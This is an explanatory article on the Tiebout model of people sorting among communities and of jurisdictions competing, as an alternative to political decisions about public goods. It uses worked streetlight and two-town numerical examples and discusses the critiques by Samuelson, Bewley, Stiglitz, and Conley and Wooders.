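# Sorting and competition among jurisdictions as alternatives to political decision-making

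## What problem are sorting and competition meant to solve?

A town that runs a public school has to settle on one level of spending, although its residents want different levels. Parents of young children may accept a higher tax for smaller classes, while a retired couple would rather keep the money. People who share institutions usually settle such disagreements through politics. They argue and vote, and the losing side lives with the result. Since the 1950s economists, later joined by lawyers and political scientists, have studied a different method, in which many communities each set their own rules, taxes and services. People choose the community that suits them, and the communities compete for members, firms and capital.

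A jurisdiction is any body, such as a town, state or country, that sets rules, taxes or services for everyone within its bounds. Someone who dislikes what a jurisdiction does can try to change it from within by voting, protest or argument, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice, or leave, which he called exit.

### Public goods and Samuelson's rule

The case for relying on exit grew out of a problem with public goods. A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude users. National defence is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives the example of a man who pays for a streetlight outside his house and cannot stop his neighbour from benefiting. A loaf of bread has neither property. A local public good is one whose benefits stop at the edge of one community. Stiglitz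 (1982) observes in *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout* that the public library in Princeton does nothing for the citizens of Houston.

Schools only partly fit the definition. Classrooms fill up, and a school can turn a child away, but everyone in a town gains something from having educated neighbours. Most of what governments provide is mixed in this way, but the theory starts with the pure case because the problem is clearest there.

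Economists judge the provision of public goods by whether it is efficient, meaning that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Paul Samuelson, who traced the underlying theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years, put it into mathematical form in a 1954 article. Under his rule, a public good should be provided up to the point where the sum of everyone's marginal benefits (what one more unit is worth to each person) equals the marginal cost (what that unit costs to supply).

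Suppose three neighbours live on a dark road where each streetlight costs $90. The table shows the dollar value each neighbour places on each additional light.

| | First light | Second light | Third light | Fourth light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Ben | 40 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Clara | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum | 130 | 100 | 78 | 26 |

Lights come in whole numbers, so the neighbours should stop at the last one whose combined value to them covers its cost. That is the second light, which is worth $100 and costs $90. A third would also cost $90 but would be worth only $78. If each neighbour paid nine tenths of what the second light is worth to them (Anna $63, Ben $22.50, Clara $4.50), the payments would cover its cost exactly and all three would gain.

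We add the three values together because all three people use the same light. With bread, each buyer compares the price of a loaf with what it is worth to him alone, and the market reaches an efficient result without anyone adding up values. If the neighbours bought streetlights this way, the road would stay dark, because even Anna values the first light at less than $90.

The rule does not determine who should pay. Many ways of dividing the cost are efficient, and they leave different people better off. Samuelson treated the choice among them as an ethical question that economists could not answer scientifically.

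### Why people understate what they want

Applying the rule requires the numbers in the table, which only Anna, Ben and Clara know. Economists use the term "preference revelation" for getting people to show truthfully how much they want a public good.

Suppose a town official asks each neighbour what the second light is worth and divides the $90 cost in proportion to the answers. Ben's honest answer of $25 would cost him $22.50. If he says $15 and the others answer honestly, the total is still $90, so he gets the light and pays only $15. Anna would likewise save $3 by saying $60 instead of $70. But if both understate the light's value, the total falls to $80, the light appears not to be worth its cost, and nobody gets it. A shopper has no such reason to lie about wanting a loaf of bread, because he would go home without one.

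Charles Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, described the "rational" taxpayer as someone who understates his wants in the hope of enjoying a service while escaping the tax. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, finds the first clear English statement of this reasoning in a 1939 footnote by Richard Musgrave, a German-born economist who became a leading authority on public finance. Musgrave argued that when many people contribute to a service, one person gains by paying less, because the smaller payment makes no noticeable difference to the supply and provokes no reprisal. If everyone reasons this way, the service shrinks. Economists now call this free riding. Musgrave did not think people were purely selfish, and wrote in his dissertation that political action had both egoistic and altruistic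 motives.

Experiments support him. In a typical experiment, ten students receive €10 each and decide in private how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all ten give everything, each goes home with €20. A lone student who keeps his money while the rest give theirs ends up with €28, so a selfish player free rides and gives nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total contributions usually come to between 40 and 60 per cent of the ideal and then decline as the game is repeated, though never to the zero that the simple theory predicts.

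Since the 1970s economists have also known of procedures that give people no reason to lie about what a project is worth to them. In the best known, the Groves–Clarke mechanism, each person reports a net gain or loss from the project. The project goes ahead if the reports add up to zero or more, and each person then receives the sum of everybody else's reports, or pays it if that sum is negative. Suppose the neighbours use this mechanism to decide on the second streetlight, with each paying an equal $30 share of the cost. Anna's net gain is $40, Ben's loss is $5 and Clara's is $25, so the total is $10 and the light is built. Anna then pays another $30, Ben receives $15 and Clara receives $35, which leaves each of them $10 ahead. Each person's gain now equals the group's total gain, so nobody can benefit from lying. But the side payments require a net $20 from outside the group, for a light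 whose net value is $10. Versions that avoid these payments waste resources in other ways.

*Sorting Charles Tiebout* (Singleton 2015) reports from their letters that Samuelson later told Musgrave his own 1954 view of free riding had been "too nihilistic". In the 1950s, though, neither man had a way to overcome free riding, and they drew somewhat different conclusions. Musgrave reasoned that because people will not truthfully say how much they value a public good or pay for it voluntarily, its level has to be set politically and taxes have to be compulsory. He had already rejected a requirement of unanimous consent in 1941, because free riders would block everything. Samuelson agreed that no market could provide public goods efficiently and that some central authority was necessary, but he had less faith in voting. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* quotes his 1955 remark on the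 "fatal inability" of any decentralised market or voting mechanism to find the best level. Samuelson accepted politics as the remaining method without claiming that it would get the level right.

### What a majority decides for everyone else

The same road illustrates his doubt. Suppose the three neighbours vote on each light in turn and split its $90 cost equally, at $30 each. Anna and Ben vote for the first light, which is worth more than $30 to each of them, and it passes. Ben and Clara vote against the second, which fails even though it is worth $100 in total. Majority rule counts how many people want something but ignores how much they want it. The result tends to follow the preferences of the person in the middle, whom economists call the median voter. Here that is Ben, who gets exactly what he wants.

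The other two do not. Anna would have chosen three lights and has one. Clara pays $30 for something worth $10 to her, and she cannot decline it because every resident consumes whatever level of a public good the community has chosen. Tiebout made the same point about defence. A majority that favours spending $42.7 billion a year sets the budget for everybody, and its members object to letting people who want less defence pay less.

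Anna might try to buy Ben's vote for the second light, but Ben would then have reason to exaggerate his reluctance, which is the revelation problem again. She and Clara can also use voice, arguing their case and waiting for the next election. That may be enough for people who lose on one question and win on the next. It helps much less if the same people lose every time, as childless households might in a town full of young families.

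### The alternative: choosing and competing

The alternative to political decision-making has two parts, sorting and regulatory competition. In sorting, people move to the community whose rules, taxes and services suit them best. In regulatory competition, governments change their rules or taxes to attract or keep mobile people, firms or capital. Sorting could in principle work even if towns never changed their policies, provided they differed enough to begin with, but regulatory competition requires governments to notice who is coming and going and to respond.

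Sorting could help three villages like the one above, each of which contains an Anna, a Ben and a Clara and has voted for one light. If the three Annas move into one village, the three Bens into another and the three Claras into the last, the Annas will agree on three lights, the Bens on one and the Claras on none. No one is outvoted or has to tell an official what a light is worth to them. Each Anna's gain rises from $50 to $120, each Ben's stays at $10, and each Clara goes from losing $20 to losing nothing. The number of lights in every village now satisfies Samuelson's rule. This result assumes that moving is free and that each village's lights benefit only its own residents. Tiebout's model also relied on other assumptions.

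Competition is also meant to address weak incentives in politics. Citizens have little incentive to find out which officials run things well, and officials have little incentive to run them well. In Stiglitz's reading of Tiebout, local officials are like firms that can lose customers, because residents can leave for a town with better or cheaper services.

None of this applies to goods that a whole nation shares, and Tiebout accepted the Musgrave–Samuelson analysis for federal spending. But he thought local spending was a large exception. In 1954 American local governments spent about $17 billion on goods and services, while the federal government, excluding defence, spent about $15 billion.

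### How the idea began and why economists ignored it

Tiebout first proposed sorting among communities as a graduate student at the University of Michigan, in a seminar that Musgrave taught in 1951 or 1952. Musgrave had explained why the level of public goods must be decided politically, and Tiebout answered that people could shop around for the community that offered what they wanted. Decades later, in a conversation with Fischel (2006, *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*), Musgrave recalled that Tiebout had made the suggestion jokingly, so it was hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

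Tiebout did nothing with the idea for several years. By the mid-1950s he was teaching at Northwestern University in Evanston, Illinois, where a colleague without children complained over lunch about paying taxes for Evanston's schools. Tiebout told him to move to Rogers Park, just across the line in Chicago. According to a friend who was with him, Tiebout decided on the walk back that the idea was good and that he should write it up. The article appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1956. Some later critics took it for free-market politics, but Tiebout was a committed Democrat and, by his friend's account, enjoyed making a Chicago journal publish an argument that government could be efficient.

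Samuelson replied in 1958, in an appendix to an article on public spending. He granted that the proposal went some way towards a solution but raised several objections. Residents of even a supposedly uniform suburb disagree about school spending. People want to improve their community rather than abandon it, and many like living among people unlike themselves, despite the conflict this brings. He also asked whether like-minded groups should be free to "run out" on their social responsibilities, a freedom that nations do not allow their taxpayers.

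Samuelson's most technical objection compared choosing a town to choosing a spouse. If two men and two women each prefer one member of the other sex, all four get their first choice only if their preferences happen to match. Usually someone must be disappointed, and there may be no single best way to pair them. Tiebout replied that towns are not like brides, because a town, like a firm, only needs customers and has no preferences about which ones. Samuelson answered that a community has no existence apart from its people, so choosing where to live means choosing whom to associate with. Samuelson had the better of this argument, since residents plainly care who their neighbours are. Tiebout had already conceded, in a letter of May 1958, that mobility provided no formal solution, and claimed only that it made the problem smaller.

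Musgrave gave Tiebout's idea about a page in his 1959 treatise and continued to see it as an interesting special case. When Tiebout died in January 1968, other scholars had cited his article fewer than 50 times. By comparison, Ronald Coase's 1960 article on social cost was cited more than 280 times in its first twelve years.

Historians explain the neglect of Tiebout's article in different ways. Fischel blames the period. In the 1940s and 1950s, American regard for local government was at its lowest, economists were focused on the Cold War and managing the national economy, and consolidating small school districts counted as progress. Singleton puts more weight on the profession, where the people able to give Tiebout credit were indifferent and no community of researchers yet treated the behaviour of suburbs as a central question. Both accounts fit the timing of the revival. In 1969 Wallace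 Oates published a study linking house prices to local taxes and spending, which gave economists something to measure, and citations of Tiebout's article more than doubled over the following decade. By 2013 it had nearly 11,500 citations, about twice as many as the Samuelson paper it was written to qualify.

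## How can moving do the work of a vote?

Ben, on the dark road, had a reason to understate what a second streetlight was worth to him, because his answer changed his tax bill. Suppose that instead of being asked, he can choose among several three-household villages, each with a set number of lights at $90 apiece and a tax that splits the cost equally. In the village without lights, he pays nothing and gets nothing. In the one-light village, he pays $30 for a light worth $40 to him, a gain of $10. Two lights would cost him $60 and be worth $65, a gain of only $5. He picks the one-light village, so anyone who knows where he lives can tell roughly how much lighting he wants. To pretend that he cares as little about light as Clara does, he would have to live in the village without lights and give up his $10 gain.

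Tiebout built his 1956 model on this difference between saying what one wants and moving to get it. He wanted an arrangement that would force people to reveal their preferences, meet them as a market would, and tax people accordingly. In his view, politics did this badly, because officials try to satisfy a "typical voter" and tax according to ability to pay, so a person's tax need not match what the service is worth to him. A national government takes its citizens' preferences as given and tries to adjust to them, whereas local governments have more or less fixed taxes and spending, and residents choose among them. A family leaving the city may look for a suburb that spends heavily on schools, while another household cares more about a municipal golf course. Their choice to move or stay replaces the usual market test of whether a customer is willing to buy a good.

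The method depends on the village boundary. Nobody can stop Ben from enjoying a light on his own road, but people who live elsewhere get no light from it, and a village can tax everyone who lives on the road. Ben can therefore no longer enjoy the light without paying for it.

A move gives fairly coarse information about a person's preferences. Ben's choice shows that he prefers one light for $30 to the other packages on offer, but not whether he values the light at $35 or $40. If he moved to be near his job, his address would reveal very little about how much he values streetlights.

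### The seven assumptions

Tiebout made seven assumptions, and he called the result an extreme model:

1. People are fully mobile and move to the community that best satisfies their preferences, which do not change.
2. They know how communities differ in taxes and spending, and they react to the differences.
3. They have a large number of communities to choose from.
4. Jobs do not restrict where anyone lives. Tiebout suggested imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
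5. No community's services cause spillovers, meaning benefits or harms to people in other communities.
6. Every package of services has a best population size, at which it costs the least per resident.
7. Communities below their best size try to attract residents, communities above it try to lose some, and those at the right size try to stay there.

If people can move freely, know what each community offers, and have the same income wherever they live, their choice of where to live depends only on their taste in public services. With many communities to choose from, they are likely to find one that offers something close to what they want. Each community's services must also benefit only its own residents, because otherwise people could enjoy a service without living in the community that pays for it. When one town sprays its elms against Dutch elm disease, for example, the trees in the next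 town benefit too.

### The beach town

The idea of a best size is hard to reconcile with the definition of a public good. If one more resident takes nothing away from the others, every newcomer lowers everyone else's share of the cost, and the town has no reason to stop growing. Tiebout acknowledged this in a later paper, *An Economic Theory of Fiscal Decentralization* (1961), giving the example of a new family on a vacant lot, which needs no extra effort from a patrol car that already passes. A town has a best size only if something else eventually makes growth expensive. In the paper's invented figures for a police precinct, a given level of protection costs $60 per resident when the precinct covers one square mile. The cost falls to $42 at five square miles, then rises to $127 at nine, partly because patrols have further to travel.

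His 1956 example was a town with a beach. Suppose the town's package of services works best with 13,000 residents, who together want 500 yards of beach, and the town has 600 yards. It cannot double in size, because 26,000 residents would want 1,000 yards, 400 more than it has. The beach is a fixed factor, a resource that does not grow with the population. Limited land combined with zoning laws against apartment buildings would have the same effect.

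The model needs a limit like this because otherwise nothing determines how large a community should be or how many there will be. Once a community reaches the limit, more people can get its package only if another community copies it. If another 13,000 people want a beach town, they need a second one, just as extra demand for bread brings in another bakery once the first is running at its most efficient size.

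Singleton found a letter that Tiebout wrote to the *Chicago Tribune* as a 22-year-old sailor, when the United Nations was considering putting its headquarters in his home town of Greenwich, Connecticut. Tiebout signed it "Disgusted GI" and complained that the newcomers would raise taxes and planned to use the town's beaches in the summer.

In his 1956 article, Tiebout gave examples of towns below, at and above their efficient size. New suburbs such as Levittown, near New York, and Park Forest, near Chicago, were recruiting residents to reach that size. Towns that had reached it could keep newcomers out through zoning and quiet agreements among estate agents. He admitted that an oversized city trying to lose residents was harder to picture, since no sensible alderman would call his city too big. But he argued that such cities were shrinking anyway as people left for better schools and more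 parks.

As long as some towns are too large and others too small, discontented residents move from one to the other. When they stop moving, each town's taxes and spending match what its residents want. The town managers then buy police services, school supplies and so on in a national market, and their combined orders come close to the demand that people would reveal if they had to tell the truth.

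The managers in Tiebout's model never study anyone's preferences. Tiebout borrowed the phrase "adapt to" from Armen Alchian, an economist who wrote about business competition in evolutionary terms, but said that local governments do not adapt to consumers. Instead, those whose packages attract the right number of people are "adopted by" the economic system. Managers still have to watch their costs. Tiebout expected a manager whose taxes were higher than those of similar towns to lose his job, since anyone could look up what neighbouring towns charged.

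### A town for every person

To see how far this falls short of a perfect market, Tiebout compared it with what he called a more "severe" model, starting with only private goods. Suppose each community has a law requiring everyone there to spend his money in a set pattern, so much on bread and so much on shoes, and the pattern differs from one community to the next. People move to the community whose law matches what they would have bought anyway. The economy then produces exactly what it would have produced without the laws, and the only change is that a city manager, who shops for everyone, has replaced the shopkeeper as middleman.

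He then reversed the experiment and considered only public goods. Each additional unit of service costs the same, and doubling the population doubles the services needed, so large towns have no cost advantage over small ones. Infinitely many communities each announce a different spending pattern, and a community may consist of one person, so everyone can find a perfect match. Demand for public services is then the same as a market would have produced.

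Tiebout said that this model "does not make much sense". Nothing in it prevents the number of communities from equalling the number of people, and a person who is his own municipal government has stopped sharing services rather than solved the problem of how to share them. Tiebout included the model to show what it would take to match the market perfectly. Towns are useful because sharing makes services cheaper, so people put up with services that do not quite suit them. The beach-town model has to balance those savings against the poorer fit.

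### What Tiebout conceded

The beach town therefore falls short of the ideal, as Tiebout explained. If more than 13,000 people want to live there, those who cannot get in must take the next best place. They lose nothing if an identical town exists; otherwise, their loss depends on how good the nearest substitute is.

People also face moving costs, which include the expense of the move itself and the loss of things like a job, nearby family and familiar streets. Tiebout treated them as the cost of registering a demand for local services. He imagined that lifeguards across the country organise and win higher wages, which raises taxes in every town with a beach. Residents who hardly use the beach must then weigh the tax they would save elsewhere against the cost of moving. If enough of them leave for inland towns, the country employs fewer lifeguards, as it should when lifeguards become more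 expensive. If moving costs too much, they stay and pay for lifeguards they would rather do without. Higher moving costs therefore make local services match residents' wants less closely.

Tiebout did not think the cost of moving was a special weakness of local government. Shoppers also have to travel to the shop to register a demand, and a firm's best location changes whenever technology or resources change. But a family that picks the wrong town may have to sell a house and change schools, which is much harder than buying a different loaf of bread. Fischel offers a better defence. Once a household has decided to move for some other reason, such as a new job, it can compare the public services of several towns with almost no extra effort or expense. This helps only people who were going to move anyway, but a mobile country has many of them every year.

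Tiebout also granted that real people have imperfect knowledge and changeable preferences. There were few studies of how families chose a community, but he thought these studies showed that families had a "surprising awareness" of differences in local taxes and spending.

In 1961 Tiebout added the complication of income. If taxes rise with income or property, a person's share of the bill depends on how rich his neighbours are, so he may choose a town whose services suit him less well because his tax there is lower. Tiebout's example is someone who moves to a wealthy suburb that spends 12 per cent of its budget on parks. He is content with that at the low price he pays, but might prefer 8 per cent if he paid more. His richer neighbours, who do pay more, are also content with 12 per cent, but might want 18 if parks cost them as little as they cost him. They have all chosen the same town although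 their tastes differ. A move reveals what a person wants at the price he faces, as a purchase in a shop does, but residents of the same town can face different prices for the same services.

### Two towns and two kinds of people

Tiebout described the movement of people in words, but a small example makes it easier to follow what happens to everyone. The example follows the model in a later historical test of his idea. It differs from the 1956 article in one respect, which is that its towns change their spending as residents come and go.

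Suppose a hundred people live in two towns of 50. Sixty of them want their town to spend 2 thousand dollars per person on public services, and the other forty want it to spend 6 thousand. We measure each person's dissatisfaction as the square of the difference between the spending they want and the spending they get, so being 4 thousand away is four times as bad as being 2 thousand away. Each town spends the average of what its residents want, which minimizes their total dissatisfaction.

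Town A starts with 40 low-demand and 10 high-demand people and spends 2.8. Town B starts with 20 low-demand and 30 high-demand people and spends 4.4. Dissatisfaction is 128 in A and 192 in B, for a total of 320.

If the two towns merged, the average would be 3.6 and total dissatisfaction would rise to 384. If the merged town decided by majority vote, the sixty low-demand people would set spending at 2 and be content. The other forty would each have a dissatisfaction of 16, for a total of 640. Two towns produce less dissatisfaction than one even before anybody moves, because they already differ a little.

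Suppose people can now move, but the move itself is as bad for them as 6 units of dissatisfaction. A high-demand person in A has a dissatisfaction of 10.24, which would be 2.56 in B. He moves because the reduction of 7.68 is greater than 6. A low-demand person in B would reduce his dissatisfaction by only 5.12 by moving to A, so he stays.

Once all ten high-demand people have left A, however, B has 40 high-demand residents and spends 4.67, which is further from what its low-demand residents want. A now spends exactly 2, so B's low-demand residents would gain 7.11 by moving, and they leave too.

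| | Town A | A spends | Town B | B spends | Total dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 low, 10 high | 2.8 | 20 low, 30 high | 4.4 | 320 |
| After the high-demand people leave A | 40 low | 2 | 20 low, 40 high | 4.67 | 213 |
| After the low-demand people leave B | 60 low | 2 | 40 high | 6 | 0 |

Each move encourages further moves because it changes spending in both towns. When the first high-demand person leaves A for B, A's spending falls from 2.80 to 2.73 and B's rises from 4.40 to 4.43. A now suits the next high-demand person slightly less and B suits him slightly more, so his gain from moving is 8.20 instead of 7.68. The rise in B's spending also gives low-demand people there more reason to leave. After the fourth arrival, their gain from leaving exceeds 6, although none of them would have moved at the start.

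Small differences in moving costs can have large effects. At a cost of 8, nobody moves because even the high-demand people in A would gain only 7.68, so total dissatisfaction stays at 320. At 7.5, the ten high-demand people leave A but the low-demand people in B stay, and total dissatisfaction falls only to 213. At 6, it falls to zero. The model therefore predicts that communities will become less alike if moving gets cheaper over the decades.

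The outcome also depends on where people live at the start. If each town had begun with 30 low-demand and 20 high-demand people, both would spend 3.6 and nobody would have a reason to move, even if moving were free. Total dissatisfaction would be 384, the same as if the towns had merged.

People would also move if spending were settled differently. If the original towns had decided by majority vote, A would spend 2 and B would spend 6. The 30 people in the two minorities would each gain 16 by switching towns, so they would all move even at a cost of 8. Averaging gives minorities part of what they want, which can be enough to keep them where they are.

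### Why each voluntary move lowers the total

In this model, every move a person chooses to make reduces total dissatisfaction. Following the first high-demand person from A to B in steps shows why.

He moves only if he prefers B's current spending to A's, so before either town changes its spending, total dissatisfaction across the two towns falls by his gain, 7.68. Town A then resets its spending for the 49 people who remain. They could have kept the old level, so the new one cannot make them worse off as a group, and their total dissatisfaction falls by 0.21. Town B resets its spending for 51 people, including the newcomer. They too could have kept the old level, and their total falls by 0.05. Together, the move and the two resets lower total dissatisfaction by 7.94.

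The argument holds for other numbers and for any number of towns or kinds of people, so long as each town sets the level that is best for its residents in total. It also holds after subtracting moving costs, because nobody moves unless his own gain exceeds the cost. Since the total falls with every move and there are only so many ways to arrange people among the towns, the moving must eventually stop.

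The result concerns the total, but some people can lose. The low-demand people in B began with a dissatisfaction of 5.76. They ended with none, but each paid 6 to move, so they would have been slightly better off if everyone had stayed. Their town became worse for them when people with different tastes moved in, and leaving only reduced their loss.

Some worthwhile moves also never happen. At a moving cost of 8, sorting all 30 misplaced people would cost 240 and reduce dissatisfaction by 320. But the first person to leave A would gain only 7.68, less than the cost of moving, so nobody goes first. If someone did, the next person would gain 8.20, enough to justify moving.

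The argument also requires people to treat each town's spending as fixed. Someone who moves to a town in order to change it might gain less than the existing residents lose. Tiebout recognised that some people choose a community intending to change it, and that they are more likely to succeed in a small one. One newcomer makes almost no difference in a town of 50,000, but the model works best with many small communities, where this assumption is least likely to hold.

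The example also relies on each town finding the right level of spending once its residents have arrived, but Tiebout's 1956 model had no procedure for this. Robbett (2014), in *Local Institutions and the Dynamics of Community Sorting*, tested this step in laboratory experiments where people with different preferences could move freely between communities. When everyone in a community had to pay equal taxes, people sorted themselves into stable groups with the same preferences, but the groups often failed to reach the level of provision that suited them best. When residents could also vote on local taxes, every community reached the most efficient outcome for its members.

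## Under what conditions does sorting give people the services they want at the right cost?

*State and Local Government*, a set of lecture slides from Bocconi University, uses two towns and two kinds of family to show how sorting can be efficient. Half the families have children and value schools, while the other half are elderly and do not. Each town has homes for half of all the families, sets school spending by majority vote and splits the cost equally. Unless the towns start out alike, parents hold the majority in one and elderly people in the other. The elderly minority in the first town pays for schools it does not want, and an equally large minority of parents in the second has no schools, so both groups gain by changing places. After the swap, the elderly town spends nothing on schools. The parents, who are alike and pay equal shares, vote to add teachers as long as each additional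 teacher's total value to them exceeds the cost, which is Samuelson's rule.

The proof works because there is a town for each kind of family, each town has the right number of homes, parents cannot enrol their children in another town's schools, and every household pays what it costs the town to serve it. Economists hoped to prove a more general equivalent of the theorem that competitive markets for ordinary goods produce efficient results. In the decades after Tiebout's article, they found they needed some version of each of these conditions, and that several were harder to satisfy than he had suggested.

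### Enough towns, and room for new ones

If people who want three different sets of services live in two towns, at least one town contains people who disagree. *Local Public Finance* (Zidar 2018) therefore assumes that the number of jurisdictions is large relative to the number of different preferences. The number of preferences can be very large, because a town supplies all its services as a package. Ten services that can each be either basic or generous make 1,024 possible packages.

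Sorting also requires someone to open a new town when the existing ones don't offer what people want. In the earlier example of a hundred people, two towns that each began with 30 low-demand and 20 high-demand residents both spent $3,600 per person, and nobody gained by moving. A developer could open a third town and promise to spend $2,000. If moving were cheap, all 60 low-demand people would go there, and the towns they left would raise spending to the $6,000 that the remaining residents want. Stiglitz's analysis allows for this by letting any entrepreneur propose a new community with its own rules. Where no land is left, or the law forbids new towns, the wasteful arrangement can last indefinitely.

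The proofs also rule out spillovers, as Tiebout's model did.

### When one big village is better

Sorting worked well for the villages of Annas, Bens and Claras because each road had room for only three houses, so a streetlight served only three households. Suppose instead that all nine houses could stand around one square, where each light serves everyone equally well. One village of nine would build three lights for $270. Sorting into separate villages would then waste money, because the Annas would pay for three lights that the Bens and Claras could also use at no extra cost.

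| | Each Anna gains | Each Ben gains | Each Clara gains | All nine gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sorted villages | $120 | $10 | $0 | $390 |
| One village, everyone pays $30 | $180 | $50 | −$12 | $654 |
| The Claras leave, the others pay $45 | $165 | $35 | $0 | $600 |
| One village, Claras pay $10, others pay $40 | $170 | $40 | $8 | $654 |

With equal taxes the Claras lose $12 each, so they leave for a village without lights. Their use would have added nothing to the cost of the lights, which the other six households must now pay in full. The arrangement in the last row is better than sorting for all nine people, but it requires the village to know who the Claras are, and any Anna who pretends to be one saves $30. The village therefore still faces the revelation problem that moving was meant to solve.

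Stiglitz works through the same problem with two groups, one that likes public goods and one that does not. If extra residents cause no crowding and the government knows everyone's tastes, the efficient arrangement is a single community. If people are free to leave, the government can hold that community together only by taxing the two groups differently. If it cannot tell them apart, two separate communities may be the best it can achieve. A government that can measure how much each person uses the service can instead charge for use. A library might charge for each loan, although lending one more book costs almost nothing. People who care little about books would then borrow less than is efficient, but they would stay and share the expense of the building. Stiglitz's example shows that such charges, which economists usually call wasteful, can be necessary for efficiency.

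Sorting can be fully efficient only if towns reach a size at which they gain nothing from further growth. Tiebout's sixth assumption is that every package of services has a best population size. Conley and Wooders (2000), in *Anonymous Pricing in Public Goods Economies*, regard this as closer to a definition of a local public good than an assumption about one, because without it there would be no separate communities to compete.

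### Bewley's critique

In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Truman Bewley (1981) stated the more rigorous part of Tiebout's theory as a formal model. He proved that the model has an equilibrium, where nobody wants to move, and that this equilibrium is efficient. But the proof needs very special assumptions, which in his words make local public goods "essentially private".

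If collecting refuse from twice as many houses takes twice as many lorries, a household saves nothing by sharing the service with its neighbours. The town is in effect selling each household a private service, and a tax equal to the cost of serving one more household acts as the price. As with Tiebout's "severe" model, the theory is then correct but no longer addresses the problem Samuelson raised.

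In the rest of his article, Bewley relaxes the assumptions in a series of examples. Some have an inefficient equilibrium, and others have none. He concludes that Tiebout's idea does not lead to a satisfactory general theory. According to *Equivalence of the Core and Competitive Equilibrium in a Tiebout Economy* (Conley and Wooders, 1997), his main point is that a proof of Tiebout's claim must use taxes that do not depend on people's private tastes. Otherwise, the proof assumes information that governments lack. A shop, similarly, charges everyone the same price for a loaf, however much they like bread. The example of the nine households around the square does not meet this requirement. Three lights cost $30 a head and a Clara values them at $18, so no equal tax can pay for them and keep her in the village.

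### One person left over

The simplest case in which no arrangement lasts involves three people. Any two of them who form a community gain something together, say $60. One person alone gains nothing, and a community of three is so crowded that it gains nothing either. Conley and Wooders present this case in their 2000 paper and trace the problem to earlier work by Pauly and by Wooders.

Suppose Alan and Beth pair up and take $30 each, leaving Carl with nothing. Carl offers Beth $35 to join him instead, keeping $25 for himself, and she accepts. Alan, who now has nothing, offers Carl an equal split, and Carl accepts because $30 is better than $25. Beth is now left out, and the bidding starts again. However a pair divides the money, the person left out can always make one of its members a better offer.

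The same thing happens with any odd number of people, however large, because one person without a partner restarts the bidding. In the beach-town example, a country has the same problem if its beach lovers do not divide exactly into towns of 13,000.

Moving costs help here, although they were an obstacle in Tiebout's account. Suppose that everyone who joins a new community has to pay $10, and that the original pair gives Carl a third of its gain, so that all three have $20. Two people who broke away would make $60, pay $20 in moving costs and have $20 each, so they would gain nothing by leaving. In a larger population, a much smaller cost is enough. With 101 people, 50 pairs make $3,000, or $29.70 each if everyone shares it. Two people who broke away would have $30 each before moving costs, so a cost of 30 cents each keeps them in place.

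Somebody still has to collect the money and pay the person left over. Conley and Wooders suggest that a central government might tax some jurisdictions slightly and pass the revenue to less fortunate ones. The problem is minor in large countries, because the proportion of people left over falls towards zero as the population grows. Allouch, Conley and Wooders (2008) report this result, from Wooders's 1980 work, in *Anonymous Price Taking Equilibrium in Tiebout Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, where they survey the work that followed Tiebout's article. Later papers found that nearly stable arrangements exist more generally, wherever fairly small communities can achieve almost all the gains from sharing. The survey also reports that when economists assume a fixed number of towns that vote on their services, they can usually show that a stable arrangement exists, but it is generally inefficient.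 To show that an efficient one exists, they need either restrictive conditions or the assumption of large populations and small communities.

The first positive results assumed that people care only how many neighbours they have. In a school, it also matters who the neighbours are, because children learn from one another. An efficient tax would then have to charge or reward each household for its effect on the rest. Conley and Wooders (1997) show that this is possible without knowing anyone's tastes, so long as the effect depends on something that others can see. For example, a plumber's taste in cars doesn't change how useful he is to a town, so the town needs to know only that he is a plumber. The result fails if the relevant trait is hidden, though they point out that ordinary markets fail for the same reason when buyers or sellers hide something that matters to the other side. Their solution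 also needs an admission price for every kind of resident in every possible community, including communities that nobody has founded, and town councils do not set taxes that way.

### Too many people, too few towns, the wrong services

Stiglitz accepts that sorting can be efficient if there are infinitely many people of each type and enough communities. No single community can then affect how well off people would be elsewhere. If it offers a type of person a little less than they can get elsewhere, everyone of that type leaves, and if it offers a little more, they move in in large numbers. He calls these assumptions "very special and unreasonable", and says that without them the allocation of people, the number of communities and the level of services can each be wrong.

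People can end up in the wrong places even if they all want the same thing. Suppose a hundred identical people live on two islands. Each island is best with 55 residents, because with fewer, each would pay more for the harbour, and with more, land would run short. Each resident's well-being is 60.25 − (n − 55)²/100, where n is the island's population.

| Residents on the two islands | Well-being on the larger | Well-being on the smaller | Average |
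|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 51 and 49 | 60.09 | 59.89 | 59.99 |
| 70 and 30 | 58 | 54 | 56.8 |
| 90 and 10 | 48 | 40 | 47.2 |
| 100 and 0 | 40 | – | 40 |

An even split is the best arrangement, but it does not last. The first person to move gains 0.09, as does each of his 50 new neighbours. Each of the 49 people he leaves behind loses 0.11, a larger loss in total, but he has no reason to consider it. His old island is now slightly worse than his new one, so someone else follows him, and this continues until everybody lives on one crowded island with a well-being of 40. Nobody goes back, because a person alone on the other island would have about 31. In the earlier example of two towns, every voluntary move lowered total dissatisfaction, because newcomers paid for exactly what they received and did not change the cost for anyone else. Tresch (2008), in *Public Sector Economics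 Chapter Summaries*, lists two kinds of outcome that such a model allows: this drift into a single town, and stable arrangements in which the towns have unequal populations and everyone is worse off than necessary.

If 55 people agreed to leave together, all one hundred would be better off. No individual can arrange that by moving, but a developer could. In *Local Public Goods*, a textbook chapter on urban economics, developers rent land, supply the public goods and keep the rents, from which they can infer what residents want without asking them. In a village of three Annas with two streetlights, a third light is worth $60 to each Anna, so competition for the houses raises each rent by $60, or $180 in all. The light costs $90, so the developer builds it. A fourth would raise total rents by only $60, so he stops at three, as Samuelson's rule requires. Developers keep founding towns as long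 as they can make a profit, which also brings the number of towns to the right level.

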